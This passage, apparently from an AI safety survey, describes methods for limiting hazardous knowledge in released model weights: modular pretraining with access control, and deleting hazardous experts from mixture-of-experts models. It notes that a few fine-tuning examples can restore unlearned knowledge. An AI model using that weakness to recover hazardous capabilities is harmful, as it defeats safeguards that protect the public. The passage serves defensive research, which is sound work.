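Unlearning isn't dependable for released weights either, because fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what a model has unlearned, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out. The paper instead trains a model so that dual-use subjects stay separate from the rest and a provider can control access to each. In one test, an 800-million-parameter model learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp this way. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026)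 works with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. It moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts, deletes those experts from the public version and uses light RMU training to clean up what remains. Approved users get the complete model. The provider must maintain two versions, whereas Token Inoculation needs only one, but the public version no longer relies on a secret token to protect the knowledge in the deleted experts.
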